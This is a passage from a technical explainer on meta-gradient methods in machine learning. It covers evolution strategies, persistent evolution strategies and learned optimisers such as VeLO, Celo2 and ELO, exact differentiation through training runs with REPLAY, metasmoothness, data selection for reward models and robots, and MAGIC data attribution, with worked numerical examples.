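Longer windows reduce this bias but make the gradients less stable. When the same researchers trained learned optimisers with fixed windows, windows of 10 or 100 steps gave poor results, and windows of 1,000 steps gave results that varied widely between random seeds.

Their solution was to change the outer loss $L(\theta)$ slightly before estimating its gradient. They replaced it with a smoothed objective, its average over random perturbations of the meta-parameters $\theta$:

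$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon)\big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

with $\sigma = 0.1$ in every experiment. In the earlier example of a wide bowl with a fine sine ripple of 16 waves per unit, this smoothing shrinks the ripple by a factor of about $10^{22}$ and leaves the bowl's slope unchanged. The smoothed loss favours settings whose neighbours also do well, since a narrow dip in the loss disappears in the average.

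The expectation has no closed form for a training run, so the outer loop has to estimate its gradient from samples. One estimate backpropagates through runs with perturbed meta-parameters and averages the gradients,

$$g_{\text{bp}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon_s).$$

The other uses evolution strategies, which need only the losses. With perturbations in opposite pairs, it is

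$$g_{\text{es}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\epsilon_s}{2\sigma^2}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon_s)-L(\theta-\epsilon_s)\big].$$

If the loss is lower at $\theta+\epsilon_s$ than at $\theta-\epsilon_s$, this pair pushes the update towards $\theta+\epsilon_s$. Both estimates equal the gradient of the smoothed loss on average, but their variances can differ enormously.

On the rippled bowl at $x=5$, each backpropagated sample includes the ripple's full slope at one point, so its variance is about 50, although the gradient being estimated is only 0.1. An evolution strategies estimate from one pair of loss values has a variance of about 0.5, because the ripple can change a loss by only 0.1 however steep it is. Doubling the number of waves would quadruple the variance of backpropagation and hardly affect that of evolution strategies. Without the ripple, backpropagation has the lower variance, at $4\times10^{-6}$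 compared with 0.02 for evolution strategies.

Since neither estimate is better everywhere, the 2019 method combines them, giving each a weight inversely proportional to its variance:

$$g=\frac{g_{\text{bp}}/v_{\text{bp}}+g_{\text{es}}/v_{\text{es}}}{1/v_{\text{bp}}+1/v_{\text{es}}}.$$

Here $v_{\text{bp}}$ and $v_{\text{es}}$ are the variances that the outer loop measures across samples computed in parallel. If these measurements are accurate and the estimates are independent, the combined estimate's variance is at most the smaller of the two. The variances should come from separate samples to avoid a new bias, but reusing the same samples worked well in practice.

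Early in the learned optimiser's training, the variance of the backpropagated estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of evolution strategies. By the end, it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, while the variance of evolution strategies had stayed roughly constant. The formula therefore gave backpropagation almost all the weight at first, but only about $10^{-20}$ by the end. The researchers also lengthened the windows from 50 to 10,000 steps over the first 5,000 outer updates, which probably explains part of the change.

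The combined method trained more reliably than either estimate alone. The target problem was to train a convolutional network with 20,000 weights for 10,000 steps to sort images into ten classes. The learned optimiser beat a version of Adam on most of 100 test tasks with new classes, although the researchers had tried more than 2,000 combinations of eight settings for Adam. The learned optimiser was also faster in wall-clock time. An optimiser trained to minimise training loss did poorly on test images because its outer loss did not penalise overfitting. One trained on validation loss reached a lower test loss than Adam.

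### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies applied to whole training runs have no truncation bias, but each update of the meta-parameters requires complete runs. Applying them to short windows allows more frequent updates but brings back the bias, because the standard truncated version starts all perturbed copies from the same state at each window. This erases any effect of earlier perturbations.

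Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, keep those effects. Their method, PES, maintains a set of training runs side by side and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a fresh perturbation $\epsilon$ for each run, in opposite pairs.
2. Continue each run from its own previous state for one window, using $\theta+\epsilon$, and record the loss.
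3. Add $\epsilon$ to that run's running total $\xi$ of all its perturbations so far.
4. Multiply the window's loss by $\xi/\sigma^2$, average over the runs, and use the result to update $\theta$.

Ordinary truncated evolution strategies multiply the loss by the current $\epsilon$ instead of $\xi$. To see the difference, suppose that two perturbations $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, in successive windows, change the loss in the second window by

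$$-3\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2.$$

If $\theta$ is a learning rate, this means that raising it earlier would have lowered the present loss more than raising it now increases that loss. Multiplying this change by $\epsilon_2$, averaging, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives $+1$, which favours a lower rate. Using $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ instead gives $-3+1=-2$, because the cross terms average to zero, and this correctly favours a higher rate. The loss in a window cannot depend on later perturbations, so PES can compute each window's contribution as soon as the window ends. The horizon extends back to the start of the run even though each window is short.

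PES is unbiased for a smoothed loss, and for the original loss if it is quadratic. This holds when the meta-parameters stay fixed during the run. In practice, the outer loop changes them after every window, so each run's state partly reflects older values. Vicol and colleagues recommend small outer learning rates to limit this effect, but these also slow the outer loop.

The running total can also add noise, since it includes more perturbations after every window. When the researchers tested a tiny language model on one text sequence split into increasingly many windows, the variance first fell and then grew linearly with the number of windows. Adding the backpropagated gradient from only the latest window reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100. Backpropagation can therefore still help over short distances, where gradients have few steps in which to explode.

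Vicol and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' MNIST learning-rate problem with runs of 5,000 steps. With windows of 10 or 100 steps, truncated evolution strategies settled on a poor schedule and PES found the right one. When they trained a learned optimiser on 1,000-step runs with four-step windows, PES reached lower losses than truncated evolution strategies and varied less between random starts. PES needs only loss values, so it can optimise quantities without a useful derivative, such as accuracy or the number of hidden units. In reinforcement learning, researchers have countered short horizons with bootstrapped targets, which use further updates of the learner to set a goal for the current ones.

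### VeLO

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) scaled up learned optimisation, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at roughly ten times the compute used for GPT-3. In VeLO, a larger network generates the weights of the tiny network that updates each parameter. The larger network receives summaries of each layer, the current loss and the fraction of training completed.

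VeLO was trained with evolution strategies on full-length runs, without truncating them or backpropagating through them. This made it possible to use the final training loss as the outer loss, which gave better results than the average loss over the run. The training covered a wide range of small tasks, first with runs of up to 20,000 steps and then with some of up to 200,000.

VeLO's training objective counts only the final loss, so it doesn't reward lowering the loss early. The loss can plateau or rise partway through a run, and in two test problems it dropped sharply just before the end. VeLO also learned to warm up and then shrink its steps without being programmed to do so. As with the high-then-low schedule in the two-direction example, a higher loss partway through can lead to a lower loss at the end.

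The outer loss also doesn't measure anything after the last step. VeLO must be given the planned number of steps in advance, and it does badly when used to continue a finished run. Across 620 tasks, carrying on past the planned end was the worst of the tested ways to continue in 52 per cent of cases. Restarting VeLO on the trained network often made the loss rise sharply, partly because VeLO had been trained only on runs that started from random weights.

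VeLO's developers reported that, on a benchmark of 83 small tasks, it trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times as fast on about half. Outside its training range it lost this advantage, falling behind tuned optimisers on models above about 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned baseline.

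Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO against five standard optimisers at default settings on four larger workloads from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. The planned number of steps, which VeLO takes as an input, needed tuning. In one workload VeLO reached the target training loss within the time limit only when this input was set to 75 per cent of the true number of steps, and in another only when it was set to the full number.

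VeLO performed best in some comparisons, such as validation loss on ImageNet, but not consistently. On a speed score where 1 means fastest on every workload, it scored 0.19 for reaching training targets by wall-clock time, while Adam scored 1.00. For validation targets, VeLO scored 0.71, ahead of all five standard optimisers. Rezk and colleagues attribute this partly to VeLO's slower steps, which can act as early stopping on tasks where longer training leads to overfitting. Four workloads are a small sample, but the result weakens the economic case for VeLO, since the compute spent training it is worthwhile only if it saves time on many new problems.

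### Celo2 and ELO

*Celo2* uses less compute by learning less of the optimiser. Its small network determines the form of the update, and a fixed rule then scales the update to a standard size. The user sets the learning rate and its schedule, as with Adam. For weight matrices, Celo2 adds a step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser, that makes an update about equally strong in every direction.

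With this division of labour, the optimiser no longer learns the schedule, which short horizons distort most. A schedule learned on 2,000-step runs may be wrong for a run of 50,000 steps, but a rule for choosing directions can carry over more easily. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the failure of their previous optimiser, Celo, on large tasks to its learned schedule.

Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours and used four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. The runs lasted from 100 to 2,000 steps, and PES updated the optimiser every 50 steps. Celo2 then stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used for meta-training. On an ImageNet classifier trained for 50,000 steps, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. These comparisons come from Celo2's own developers, who tried seven learning rates for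 Celo2 but left VeLO on its automatic settings.

Celo2 still trains only on short practice runs that start from random weights. Huang, Thérien and colleagues argued in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (July 2026) that these restarts waste compute on early steps that the optimiser already handles well. After each practice run, their training method, ELO, finds the step with the lowest loss, after which the run stalled or diverged, and saves the state at that step in a *resume buffer*. The next run starts from the saved state with probability 0.8, and otherwise from random weights. A chain of resumed runs can go far beyond 2,000 steps, and with a resume probability of 0.9, the latest step reached was 91,221.

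The buffer alone made training unstable, because it exposed a weak optimiser to late, difficult stages of training. ELO therefore adds *expert supervision* from a hand-designed optimiser. At every inner step, the weights move by a mixture of the expert's update and the learned one, and the outer loss is a mixture of imitation and task performance:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{imitation}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{task}}.$$

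The imitation loss compares the direction and size of the two updates, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. During meta-training, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 in both mixtures. At the start, only the expert moves the inner network's weights, so the learned optimiser's updates don't affect later steps and the signal is myopic. The look-ahead part grows with $\alpha$, and by the end the optimiser is trained only on the loss it achieves.

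For one simple learned optimiser, expert supervision without the buffer substantially improved the training of a small language model. Adding the buffer improved it further, and this advantage grew later in the run. Imitation therefore accounts for a large part of ELO's gain, and better coverage of long horizons accounts for another part.

ELO uses the same kind of tiny image tasks as Celo2, and PES with 50-step windows. When ELO was applied to Celo2's design with Muon as the expert, meta-training took 6 hours 25 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The resulting optimiser, ELO-Celo2, reached a lower validation loss than tuned Muon and tuned AdamW (a common variant of Adam) on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss, but ELO-Celo2 beat AdamW and the original Celo2.

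The win at 124 million parameters is not a fully independent test, because Huang and colleagues used validation loss on that task to choose the resume probability. They acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and they had not tried meta-training on larger tasks. Muon's lead at the largest size matters most in practice, because saving compute is most valuable on large models.

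The look-ahead objective can be used to train optimisers. VeLO, Celo2 and ELO all reward an update for its effect on later training, but none backpropagates through the run to measure that effect. Their gradient estimates become noisier as the number of meta-parameters grows. For a linear loss with $P$ meta-parameters, one pair of perturbations gives an estimate whose total variance is $P+1$ times the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging can control this noise for the simpler network in the ELO experiments, which has about 2,400 weights. Controlling it is far harder when the meta-parameters are millions of data weights or a model's own starting weights.

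## Differentiating a whole training run exactly

With millions of meta-parameters, one exact backward sweep has a large advantage over the noisy estimates of evolution strategies, but storing the training states for it takes a lot of memory. For a model with two billion weights trained with Adam, one state takes about 24 gigabytes, because it holds each weight and two running averages at four bytes per number. Storing every state of a 10,000-step run would take 240 terabytes.

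### Running training backwards

One way to avoid storing the states is to run training in reverse and recompute them. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams did this in 2015 for gradient descent with momentum. This optimiser keeps a velocity $v$, a decaying average of past downhill steps, and moves the weights along it:

$$v_{t+1}=\gamma v_t-(1-\gamma)\,g_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+a\,v_{t+1},$$

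where $g_t$ is the gradient, $a$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ the momentum coefficient. Someone who has only the final weights and velocity can subtract $a\,v_{t+1}$ to get the previous weights, compute the gradient there again, and solve the first equation for the previous velocity. Repeating this leads back to the start of the run.

The plain version fails on a real computer because of rounding. Each forward step multiplies the velocity by $\gamma$, and rounding discards the lowest digits. Each reverse step divides by $\gamma$, which enlarges the rounding errors. At $\gamma=0.9$ an error grows by 11 per cent per step, or about 38,000-fold over 100 steps. Setting $\gamma=1$ would lose nothing, but training would never settle. This trade-off is unavoidable because training that converges takes many starting points to nearly the same final state, so the starting point can't be recovered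 from the final state alone.

Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored the lost information by writing weights and velocities as integers and keeping the remainder of each division. Multiplying by 0.9 discards about 0.15 bits per number on average, whereas storing the number itself takes 32 bits, so memory use falls by a factor of about 200.

They used this method to tune 800 learning rates for a small MNIST network, with separate rates for each of 100 steps, for each of four layers, and for weights and biases. The learned rates for every layer were lower in the last ten steps, which resembles the high-then-low schedules that Wu and colleagues later derived. They also learned a training set of ten images from blank pictures by treating each pixel as a meta-parameter. But they chose not to tune the starting weights, citing "philosophical vertigo". If the starting weights were tuned and the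 inner learning rates were zero, the training data would have no effect, and the outer loop would be training the network on the validation set.

Franceschi and colleagues pointed out that reverse mode doesn't need reversible steps if the states are available some other way. This matters because plain gradient descent without momentum is not reversible, and large-scale training software does not support the fixed-precision numbers that the 2015 method needs.

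### REPLAY

Engstrom and colleagues recover old states by running training forwards again. Their algorithm, REPLAY, fixes the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that repeating the steps from a saved state always gives the same later states. It then splits the run into $k$ segments, splits each segment into $k$ smaller ones, and so on. For 10,000 steps and $k=10$ it works as follows:

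1. Train for all 10,000 steps, saving the states at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000.
2. Return to step 9,000 and repeat the last 1,000 steps, saving every hundredth state.
3. Return to step 9,900 and repeat the last 100 steps, saving every tenth state.
4. Return to step 9,990 and repeat the last ten steps, saving every state.
5. Backpropagate through these ten steps and delete their states. Then do the same from step 9,980, and continue towards step 0, subdividing each earlier segment when the sweep reaches it.

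There are $\log_{10} 10{,}000 = 4$ levels with about ten saved states each, so REPLAY stores about 40 states instead of 10,000. In general it stores about $k\log_k T$ states. It repeats each training step about once per level, so the total is $1+\log_k T$ training runs, or five in this case. For the two-billion-weight model, storage drops from 240 terabytes to just under one. A different $k$ trades memory against computation:

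| Segments per level ($k$) | States stored | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 27 | about 14 |
| 10 | 40 | 5 |
| 100 | 200 | 3 |

These figures leave out the backward sweep. Every training step contains a backward pass to compute its gradient, and the sweep has to run backwards through that pass too. This takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The 2025 implementation also needed 32-bit numbers and had none of the specialised code that speeds up ordinary training.

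The derivative is exact for one run, with one data order and one set of random choices. A different data order could give a different derivative. Maclaurin and colleagues dealt with this by drawing a new random seed for every outer update.

### Metasmoothness

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the exact gradients were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the setup. Chaotic training is one likely reason. Another is Adam, which divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root grows without limit near zero, so a weight whose recent gradients are tiny can contribute an enormous derivative even when its updates are ordinary in size. The researchers added a small constant inside the root, as low as $10^{-17}$ in one experiment, to keep the derivative from growing too large.

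A finite gradient can still be useless if it changes too quickly. Optimisation theory calls a function $\beta$-smooth if moving a distance $r$ changes its gradient by at most $\beta r$. For such a function, a gradient step of size $1/\beta$ is certain to lower the value unless the gradient is already zero. Checking this for a training run would mean retraining with every possible setup, so Engstrom and colleagues check it along one direction. Let $f(z)$ be the outer loss after training with meta-parameters $z$, let $v$ be a direction, and let $h$ be a small step. The estimated slope is

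$$\Delta(z)=\frac{f(z+hv)-f(z)}{h},$$

and the *metasmoothness* of the training routine is how fast this slope changes:

$$S=\left|\frac{\Delta(z+hv)-\Delta(z)}{h}\right|.$$

Despite the name, a lower $S$ means a smoother routine. With $h=0.1$, outer losses of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96 at $z$, $z+hv$ and $z+2hv$ give two slopes of $-0.2$, so $S=0$. Losses of 1.00, 0.98 and 1.03 give slopes of $-0.2$ and $+0.5$, so $S=7$. Measuring $S$ takes three training runs and no meta-gradient, so a bug in the meta-gradient code cannot affect it.

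A value such as 7 is hard to interpret, and it depends on the choice of outer loss. The researchers therefore use a second score that compares the trained weights directly. Let $w_i^{(0)}$, $w_i^{(1)}$ and $w_i^{(2)}$ be the final values of weight $i$ in the three runs, and let $d_i=|w_i^{(2)}-w_i^{(0)}|$. The score is

$$\hat S=\sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\;\mathrm{sign}\big(w_i^{(1)}-w_i^{(0)}\big)\;\mathrm{sign}\big(w_i^{(2)}-w_i^{(1)}\big).$$

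The smoothness score lies between $-1$ and 1, and higher is smoother. A weight counts positively if it keeps moving in the same direction as the setup changes and negatively if it turns back. Suppose the first of three weights changes by $+0.3$ and then $+0.2$, the second by $-0.1$ and then $-0.3$, and the third by $+0.2$ and then $-0.1$. Their net changes are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in size, so the score is $0.5+0.4-0.1=0.8$.

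Complete chaos gives a score near zero. Suppose the three final values of a weight were independent draws from the same distribution. The middle run's value would lie between the other two a third of the time, and the weight would then contribute the full range of the three values, with a positive sign. Otherwise it would contribute one of the two gaps between neighbouring values, with equal probability and a negative sign. These two gaps add up to the range, so the contributions cancel on average.

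Engstrom and colleagues measured this score for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The meta-parameters were changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images, about three million numbers in all, and $v$ was a random direction. Standard versions of the training routine were not metasmooth. Three changes consistently raised the score:

- making the network wider;
- placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, before the activation function instead of after it;
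- scaling down the network's final outputs.

The benefit of width agrees with what Kwok and colleagues found in ordinary training. Some of the most accurate routines had low smoothness scores, but the smoothest routines were nearly as accurate as the best. One smooth routine reached 92.4 per cent accuracy on the test images, compared with 92.8 per cent for its standard counterpart.

The score also predicted whether the gradients were useful, since meta-gradient steps changed the validation loss more in the smoother routines. This is encouraging, given that the score is measured at one point and in one direction. Unlike the smoothed objective of Metz and colleagues, metasmoothness guides changes to the inner training process, so it only helps engineers who are free to change that process.

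### Metagradient descent

*Metagradient descent* means training a model, computing the exact meta-gradient, updating the setup with it, and training again from scratch. Engstrom and colleagues applied it mainly to choosing training data. To decide how many copies of each example to include, they use continuous weights as follows:

1. Start training on the current selection of data.
2. At one chosen step, add the loss on every candidate example $i$ to the training loss, multiplied by a weight $z_i$. Every $z_i$ is zero, so the run itself doesn't change, but the final model now has a derivative with respect to each one.
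3. Finish training and compute the derivative of the target loss with respect to every $z_i$. A negative value predicts that a little more of example $i$ would lower the target loss.
4. For a random part of the candidates, add one copy of each example with a negative derivative and remove one copy of each example with a positive one.
5. Train again on the new selection.

The main test was DataComp-small, a competition in choosing data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The organisers fix the training recipe and provide a pool of 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the web. Entrants choose which pairs to train on and are scored on the model's average performance over 38 tasks. Metagradient descent beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten randomly chosen data, and it overtook the earlier methods within a few outer steps. About a fifth of the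 pool was no longer online, so the researchers had less data to choose from than earlier entrants.

The target loss was computed on separate examples from many of the same tasks used for testing. The outer loop therefore favoured data that prepared a model for these particular tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about data quality in general.

The candidate weights entered at step 2,800 of 3,125, so the derivative passed through only the last 325 steps, about a tenth of the run. The researchers picked this step because it made training most metasmooth. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that a late starting point avoids the most sensitive part of training. However, the method measures an example's value only near the end of training and assumes that this value is similar throughout.

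In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues selected data from 270,679 examples to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model of about two billion parameters, to follow instructions. The weights on the examples entered training 150 steps before the end. The comparison method, LESS, also selects examples by their estimated influence on a target task.

| Test | All data | LESS | Metagradient descent |
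|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 35.2% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 41.8% | 42.5% |

The gains over training on all the data are 1.5 points on BBH and 1.3 points on MMLU. The BBH test has 920 questions, so its gain is about 14 more correct answers, and a single score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The MMLU gain is better evidence because that test has more than 18,000 questions.

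This experiment also showed signs of overfitting. The target sets contained only 23 examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU, and as the outer loop went on, the loss on those examples fell further and further below the loss on validation examples. This is unsurprising, because the outer loop was adjusting 270,679 counts to suit a few dozen examples, and an exact gradient also makes it better at fitting the quirks of those examples. The researchers limited the overfitting by using separate validation data to choose a stopping point.

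The third experiment did use the full horizon, because a learning rate affects training from the first step. Engstrom and colleagues represented the learning-rate schedule for a CIFAR-10 classifier as points joined by straight lines, and started from a poor, flat schedule. After 50 outer steps, the result matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules in a grid search. This shows that exact gradients through a whole run can guide an outer loop if the run is smooth enough. The practical gain is small, because each outer step takes several training runs' worth of computation and the steps must run in sequence, while a grid search can run in parallel. The researchers advise against using the method to tune a few well-studied settings.

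Engstrom and colleagues also showed that exact meta-gradients let an attacker damage a model through its training data far more effectively than earlier methods did.

### Updating data weights several times per run

A full training run for every outer update takes a lot of compute for large models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute per update by dividing the run into $K$ segments. The method trains the model through one segment, uses REPLAY to differentiate the target loss at the end of that segment with respect to the data weights, and updates the weights. The next segment continues from the partly trained model. After the last segment, the model returns to its starting weights but the data weights carry over. With $K=10$, the outer loop makes ten updates per training run instead of one.

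This is truncation, but the segments are long, typically 5 to 10 per cent of the run, and the derivative within each one is exact. Performance fell substantially when the researchers shortened the segments to only a few steps, which they suggest may partly explain some earlier negative results with learned data weights. They class DataRater, a 2025 system that also learns a function for weighting data, as a method that differentiates through only a few steps.

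Data weights probably tolerate truncation better than learning rates do, because a mislabelled example is likely to do harm both soon after the model trains on it and later. Nobody has shown that this holds for all data, and a truncated gradient would still leave out the benefit of an example that helps only after much more training.

Driss and colleagues tested their method on reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and learn from pairs where people preferred one response to the other. They trained on 155,577 human judgements from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The target was a smaller set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons with more reliable labels. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on such pairs. With a half-billion-parameter model, ordinary training reached 0.663 on held-out target pairs, barely better than guessing, and training with learned weights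 reached 0.557. In a separate comparison, the learned weights reached 0.578, while the best method that keeps only the examples that seem most useful reached 0.619.

The target pairs could also have served as ordinary training data. For every amount of target data they tried, Driss and colleagues got the lowest test loss by using 250 pairs to guide the weights and training on the rest, rather than training on all of them. A small target set seems more useful as a guide to the large dataset than as a small addition to it.

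Learned weights also helped with artificial labels. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged 110,000 pairs to supplement 45,000 human judgements. In the full dataset, it agreed with the human judgements only 68 per cent of the time. With equal weights, adding the artificial labels gave no improvement over the human labels alone, but with learned weights the combination did better than either source alone.

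In another experiment, the outer loop optimised something that the inner loss did not measure. The researchers wanted the reward model's average scores to rank chatbots in the same order as human votes do, and measured this by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. Standard training gave a correlation of 0.541, while training the reward model directly on a differentiable version of the rank correlation gave 0.325. Keeping the standard training loss and using the ranking objective only to adjust the data weights gave 0.625. When the researchers repeated the test on nine different splits of the chatbots, this method had a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for standard training.

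Weights learned by running the outer loop on the half-billion-parameter model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with no further meta-gradients. To cover new data, Driss and colleagues replaced the separate weights with a rule that computes each example's weight from a numerical summary of its text. The rule has 4,609 adjustable numbers, however large the dataset, and it performed about as well as separate weights. It also helped on examples that were not used in the outer loop. These results come from the method's developers and cover only reward models, so they don't show how well the weights would transfer in pre-training.

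### Choosing which robot data to collect

*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses REPLAY to decide what data to collect next. Its robots learn by imitating demonstrations, which people often have to produce by remote control. Only a few target demonstrations are available from the place where the robot must work, such as a customer's kitchen, so further data has to come from elsewhere. A vision-language model proposes practice tasks, and the researchers collect a few demonstrations of each. GUILD then trains the robot's control network, computes how the weight of each demonstration affects the loss on the target demonstrations, and averages these effects for each task. The next batch of demonstrations comes from the task with the best average. GUILD recalculates the averages after every batch, because additional demonstrations of the same task tend to become less useful.

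GUILD's horizon is much shorter than in the data-selection experiments on language models. After a warm-up, it differentiates through 50 to 100 steps, or through one pass over the data if that is longer. The calculation takes 10 to 15 minutes on four GPUs. The final control networks train for 10,000 steps in simulation and 25,000 for the real robot, so GUILD uses a short, early part of fine-tuning to predict the value of data for a much longer run. These networks start from a pre-trained model, which probably helps keep the derivative stable.

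On three simulated tasks, GUILD matched or beat every other collection strategy and reached an average success rate of 65 per cent. It also did better than the average of eight roboticists who planned the data collection themselves. On four real tasks, it beat collecting equal amounts of data for each proposed task by about 25 per cent on average. Each real-world result comes from only 20 attempts, so differences on single tasks are uncertain.

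Dass and colleagues also checked whether datasets with higher average scores produced more successful robots. The rank correlations were 0.75 and 0.78 on two simulated tasks and $-0.23$ on the third, where success rates varied little. The datasets came from different collection strategies and differed in many ways, so this is only indirect evidence that the derivative is right. Checking the derivative directly requires changing the weights of particular examples, retraining, and comparing the outcome with the prediction.

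## Testing whether the exact gradient predicts retraining

The derivative with respect to an example's weight can also be used to predict the effect of removing that example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computed this derivative with REPLAY and tested the predictions by retraining.

Let $w_i$ be the weight of training example $i$, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is left out. Let $f$ be the finished model's loss on one test example, and let $\beta_i$ be the derivative of $f$ with respect to $w_i$ when every weight is 1. The forecast for removing a set of examples $R$ is

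$$f_{\text{without }R}-f_{\text{all}}\approx-\sum_{i\in R}\beta_i.$$

If $R$ contains two examples with derivatives of 0.003 and $-0.001$, the forecast is that removing them will lower the test loss by 0.002. A single backward sweep is enough to forecast the effect of removing any subset.

The exact derivative gives only an approximate forecast of retraining, because it describes infinitesimal changes in an example's weight, whereas removing the example takes its weight from 1 to 0. In a chaotic run, the derivative may hold only for changes of a billionth or less, which would make the forecast meaningless. Summing the derivatives for several examples also ignores interactions between them. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, but removing both takes the fact out of the training data.

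Like any exact meta-gradient, the forecast applies to one run with fixed random choices, a setting that Ilyas and Engstrom call *single-model* attribution. If these choices changed along with the data, part of the change in the loss would be due to chance, and no score for the data could predict that part.

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well the forecasts agree with retraining:

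1. Pick a random subset of the training data, such as 1 per cent, to remove.
2. Use the derivatives to forecast the change in loss on a test example.
3. Retrain without the subset, keeping all random choices the same, and measure the actual change.
4. Repeat this for many subsets, compute the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and average it over the test examples.

Suppose the forecasts for four subsets are 0.02, $-0.01$, 0.03 and 0, and retraining gives 0.05, $-0.02$, 0.04 and 0.01. The forecasts rank the subsets correctly except for swapping the first and third, so the LDS is 0.8. Forecasts unrelated to the retraining results would have an LDS of zero on average. The LDS depends only on the order, so it is no lower even though the first forecast is less than half the actual change.

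### MAGIC's original results

In the first of three tests, Ilyas and Engstrom trained the ResNet-9 classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 12 passes in batches of 1,000, a total of 600 steps. When 1 per cent of the images were removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods, which approximate the derivative instead of following the whole run. In the second test, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on about 270,000 instruction examples and forecast its loss on 32 general-knowledge questions. MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. In the third, MAGIC also did well on a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The forecasts became less accurate as the removed share rose towards 20 per cent, as expected from a straight-line approximation.

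These tests used favourable conditions. The image classifier had a metasmooth training routine, and both language models started from pre-trained weights. Ilyas and Engstrom report that a few hundred steps of initial training, left out of the derivative, are enough to make the rest of a run smooth. This fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that networks are most sensitive at the start of training. However, leaving out those steps means the forecasts don't cover the data used in them.

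*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each removal size. On ResNet-9, MAGIC's average score over ten seeds and 500 test images was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent removed. On a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned from a fixed checkpoint, it scored above 0.99 at both removal sizes. This test is larger than the original, but it isn't an independent replication because Ilyas is a co-author.

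MAGIC needs a separate sweep for each test example, and each sweep takes three to five times the compute of training. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of sweeps by running them on weighted combinations of test examples. With 50 sweeps for 500 images, their best method scored only 0.34 for removals of 1 per cent. An outer loop needs only one sweep because it has a single outer loss.

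### A full language-model run

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch over many thousands of steps, which is a harder case. Their GPT-2-style models had 86 million and 152 million parameters and were trained on web text mixed with synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as $88\times2=176$, explanations in words, and short code snippets.

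The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of the second kind, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them. The main model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 a third of the way through its run, and the reference model, with 86 million, reached 189. MAGIC scored each block of 512 training tokens, using the loss on the test answers as the outer loss.

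In the smaller model, the gradient that the backward sweep carries from step to step grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over 30,518 steps, this compounds to a factor of between $10^{53}$ and $10^{66}$. The largest number that the standard 32-bit format can hold is about $3.4\times10^{38}$. From a starting size near 1, the gradient passes this limit after

$$\frac{\ln(3.4\times10^{38})}{\ln 1.005}\approx 17{,}800\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{\ln(3.4\times10^{38})}{\ln 1.004}\approx 22{,}200$$

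steps. The overflow affects the blocks that the model saw first, which the sweep reaches last. By this estimate, 27 to 42 per cent of the blocks would have no finite score. Lee and colleagues found 44.7 per cent in a run of this length, so the measured growth roughly accounts for the overflow.

The scores were unusable even before they overflowed. The largest finite score was $5.5\times10^{30}$, which would mean that removing one block changes the loss by that amount, yet even an untrained language model has a loss of around 10 or less.

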